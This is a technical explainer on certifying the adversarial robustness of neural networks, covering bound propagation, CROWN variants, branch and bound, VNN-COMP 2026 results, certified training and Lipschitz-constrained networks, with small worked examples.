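$$l_{\text{out}}=W^+l_{\text{in}}+W^-u_{\text{in}}+b,\qquad u_{\text{out}}=W^+u_{\text{in}}+W^-l_{\text{in}}+b .$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits, $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones, and $b$ is the layer's offset. The lowest output comes from multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit, then adding the offset. Applying ReLU to both output limits gives the input limits for the next layer.

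The looseness can build up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees and adds an offset large enough to keep both positive. Each rotation makes the calculated intervals √2 times as wide. After eight layers, the rotations complete a full turn, so the true ranges are as wide as at the start, but the calculated intervals are 16 times as wide.

### Straight lines in place of ranges

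Linear relaxation keeps each output as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. In the small network at radius 0.1, this gives $y=2x_2$ and so the exact range. The difficulty comes when the input of a relu can be either negative or positive, because relu then has a kink and no single linear formula describes it. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses the kink between two straight lines. If the input $t$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

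$$\alpha t\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(t)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

At radius 0.4, $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The sum stays positive, but the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.3. The upper line is then about $0.81t+0.24$, and substituting it for the second relu gives

$$y\;\ge\;0.19\,x_1+1.81\,x_2-0.24 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.1$, where it is 0.05. The true minimum is 0.2, and intervals give only −0.6.

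The upper limit on $y$ depends on the slope α of the lower line. With α = 0 the limit is 2.3, and with α = 1 it is 1.8, which is exact. In a large network the best slope differs from one relu to another, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the limits. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor choice only makes the limit looser.

### Branch and bound

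Suppose the network predicts "cat" whenever $y$ is above 0.1. It is robust at radius 0.4, but the linear bound of 0.05 is too low to prove it. Branch and bound splits the problem at the second relu's kink, where $x_1-x_2=0$. If $x_1-x_2$ is at least zero, the output is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $x_1-x_2$ is at most zero, the second relu outputs zero and $y=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.7. Every perturbation falls into one of these cases, so the output is always at least 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1.

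| Lower limit on $y$ | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Linear bounds | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The limit of 0.7 in the second case is still loose. It comes from the point (0.6, 0.1), where $x_1-x_2$ is positive, so that point does not belong to the case at all. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, builds the condition into the bound. Since $x_1-x_2$ is at most zero here, adding any positive multiple of it can only lower the right-hand side:

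$$y\;\ge\;x_1+x_2+\beta\,(x_1-x_2),\qquad \beta\ge0 .$$

With β = 1 the right-hand side is $2x_1$, which is at least 1.2, the true minimum for this case. The improvement doesn't change the result for the small network, because its overall minimum lies in the other case. In a large network, a tighter bound can settle a case that would otherwise need further splits, and each of those splits doubles the number of cases below it.

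The verifier repeatedly discards the cases it has proved and splits the others at another relu. Once it has split every relu whose input can change sign, the network is linear in each remaining case, so given enough time the method either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. For networks with only a few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving each of 3,072 pixel ranges once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes, so for images verifiers usually split inside the network.

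### Why no method is fast on every network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. An adversarial example is quick to check once found, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only when $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1, and $\mathrm{relu}(c-a-b)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 have no meaning in the puzzle, so the network penalizes them with the term $a-\mathrm{relu}(2a-1)$, which is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends, and with matching terms for the other inputs. The sum of all the clause and penalty terms is zero exactly when the input solves the puzzle. Deciding whether the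 network's output can reach zero is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

If 100 ReLUs have inputs that can change sign, branch and bound may have to check up to $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$. The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and good bounds often settle most cases early. It still explains why a small change in the network or the radius can turn a proof that takes seconds into one that does not finish.

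### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, won in 2026 with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 of them with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, PyRAT came third again and NeuralSAT fell to fourth.

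One set of verification tasks, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, shows the field's progress since 2017. The first runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

Another set, of 200 tasks on CIFAR-100 networks, shows how much splitting contributes. Its designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, found 33 counterexamples and proved no images robust. α,β-CROWN, which does split, also found 33 counterexamples and proved 127 images robust within 100 seconds each.

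Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 tasks and had no answers marked wrong, whereas NeuralSAT had 94. A clean record is reassuring, but a verifier that has one may still have bugs, because the organisers notice a false claim of proof only when another tool finds a counterexample or the task's designers have planted one. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

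A certificate may also fail because of rounding. Many verifiers treat the network as a formula in exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so it may give an image very close to the decision boundary a different label from the one the proof guarantees.

The networks in the competition are also small by current standards. Its vision-transformer tasks, for example, use a radius of 1/255 and networks with only two or three layers. These networks have about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

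### Training a network that is easy to verify

Verification works much better on networks trained for it. Interval-based training, which Gowal and colleagues popularised in 2018, computes an interval for each label's score, then calculates the loss as if the correct label's score were at its lower limit and every other score at its upper limit. This loss is an upper bound on the loss at every point in the ball, so lowering it covers every direction, whereas PGD training lowers the loss only at the points its search finds.

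Training with these loose bounds can also make them tighter. Near the point (1, 0.5), the network $y=\mathrm{relu}(2x_2)$ gives the same outputs as the earlier one, and its intervals are exact. Interval-based training favours networks like this one, but it also rules out many accurate, robust networks because their intervals are wide.

Newer methods reduce this price by mixing two losses. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a weighted average of the loss on adversarial examples and the interval loss, then leaves it to branch and bound to prove what intervals cannot. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that Kaulen trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

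| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

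At 2/255 the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the narrower one, but the undecided images make this uncertain. Its robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Across all six networks, verification ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those images alone account for about 35 days of computing. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran such verification on a cluster with four H100 processors, among the fastest available, in each machine.

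At the usual radius of 8/255, interval-based training gives a clean accuracy 30 points lower than that of the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but the resulting network can be proved robust on about 35% of images.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves certified training by having the network imitate one that was trained on adversarial examples. The paper compares its gains with those of earlier work at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on larger datasets. It omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because networks with a limited Lipschitz constant have long performed best in that setting.

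### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $s$ never changes its output by more than $Ls$. Let $g$ be the gap between the score of the correct label and the next highest score. If no difference between two scores can change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, a perturbation of length $s$ leaves a gap of at least $g-Ls$, so the answer cannot change within the radius

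$$R=\frac gL .$$

The guarantee is the same in every direction because the argument does not depend on the direction of the perturbation. Calculating $g$ takes one run of the network, and $L$ is known in advance. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate therefore takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction, whereas smoothing needs up to 100,000 runs.

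Finding the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out, so designers bound it by multiplying the constants of the layers. In the small network, the first layer stretches every perturbation by √2, relu does not stretch it further, and the last layer has a constant of √2, so $L$ is at most 2. With the threshold for "cat" at 0.7, the gap at (1, 0.5) is 0.3, and dividing it by 2 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.15. This equals the margin, since the answer changes when $x_2$ falls to 0.35.

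The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often much larger than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. With five such pairs, the product would be 1,024 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be about a thousand times too small.

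Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction, so each layer has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of these constants is also 1. Keeping the weights orthogonal during training is difficult. *LipNeXt* multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation at every step, approximates that rotation to save time, and resets the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

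The paper also proves that, if the image wraps around at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Instead of relu, it takes the absolute value of some features, which keeps the slope at 1 or −1 where relu's would be zero.

These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights, while the earlier ImageNet networks the paper compares them with had fewer than 100 million. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 rose from 14.2% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network without adding data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii, which the paper attributes to robust overfitting. Adding synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data solved this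 problem.

### The best certified accuracies so far

These are among the highest deterministic results published in 2025 and 2026. The ℓ∞ figures are for networks trained with MTL-IBP and the ℓ2 figures are for LipNeXt, which used synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
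| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The figure for 8/255 is probably not the record, because Lipschitz-based methods lead at that radius. The ℓ2 results look better mainly because the radius is small. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.65 of a brightness level.

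At larger ℓ2 radii, smoothing still certifies more images. On ImageNet, the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at radius 1.5 in 2019, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at the smaller radius of 1.0. An engineer who needs a quick answer or a guarantee that holds with certainty may prefer the Lipschitz certificate.

### A different distance for each direction

All these certificates give one radius per image, set by its most vulnerable direction. Li and colleagues argue that this understates the safe region. Their example is a classifier that takes a single number between 0 and 1 and changes its answer at 0.5. For an input of 0.3, the largest safe range centred on it runs from 0.1 to 0.5, but inputs from 0 to 0.1 are also safe.

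The effect grows with the number of inputs. In the same small network, suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.7 and inputs range from 0 to 2. The largest safe square centred on (1, 0.5) extends 0.15 each way, because the answer changes when $x_2$ falls to 0.35. But the answer is "cat" whenever both inputs are between 0.35 and 2, a region with about 30 times the area of the square.

To find such regions for images, Li and colleagues give every pixel value $i$ two distances of its own, $\epsilon_1[i]$ for decreases and $\epsilon_2[i]$ for increases. They then look for the distances that maximize

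$$\sum_i\log\big(\epsilon_1[i]+\epsilon_2[i]\big),$$

which is the logarithm of the box's volume, on condition that the interval bounds still prove the label correct throughout the box. Their program, Amoeba, turns the condition into a penalty and improves the distances by gradient steps. If the final box slightly violates the condition, Amoeba shrinks all the distances by the same factor until the proof goes through. The resulting box is safe, but it may be smaller than the largest safe one because interval bounds are loose.

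On one network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the sides of the box were on average 1.41 times as long as with a single radius. They were 1.33 times as long as with an earlier method that gave each pixel value its own radius but kept the box centred on the image. The calculation took 1.53 seconds per image, compared with 1.23 for the single radius. Li and colleagues point out that with 784 pixel values, the volume grows by a factor of $1.41^{784}$, or about $10^{117}$. That factor is so large mostly because there are so many pixel values, so the 41% gain in length is more informative.

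A certified region with a larger volume can also give less protection in the direction where the network is most vulnerable. In the small network, interval bounds certify a square that extends 0.075 each way from the input. The largest-area box they can certify lets $x_2$ rise to 2 but does not let it fall at all, and lowering $x_2$ is the quickest way to change the answer. The box helps to explain the network's decisions by showing which changes are harmless. It guarantees robustness in every direction only up to the shortest distance from the input to its edge, which can never exceed the largest single radius that the same bounds can prove.
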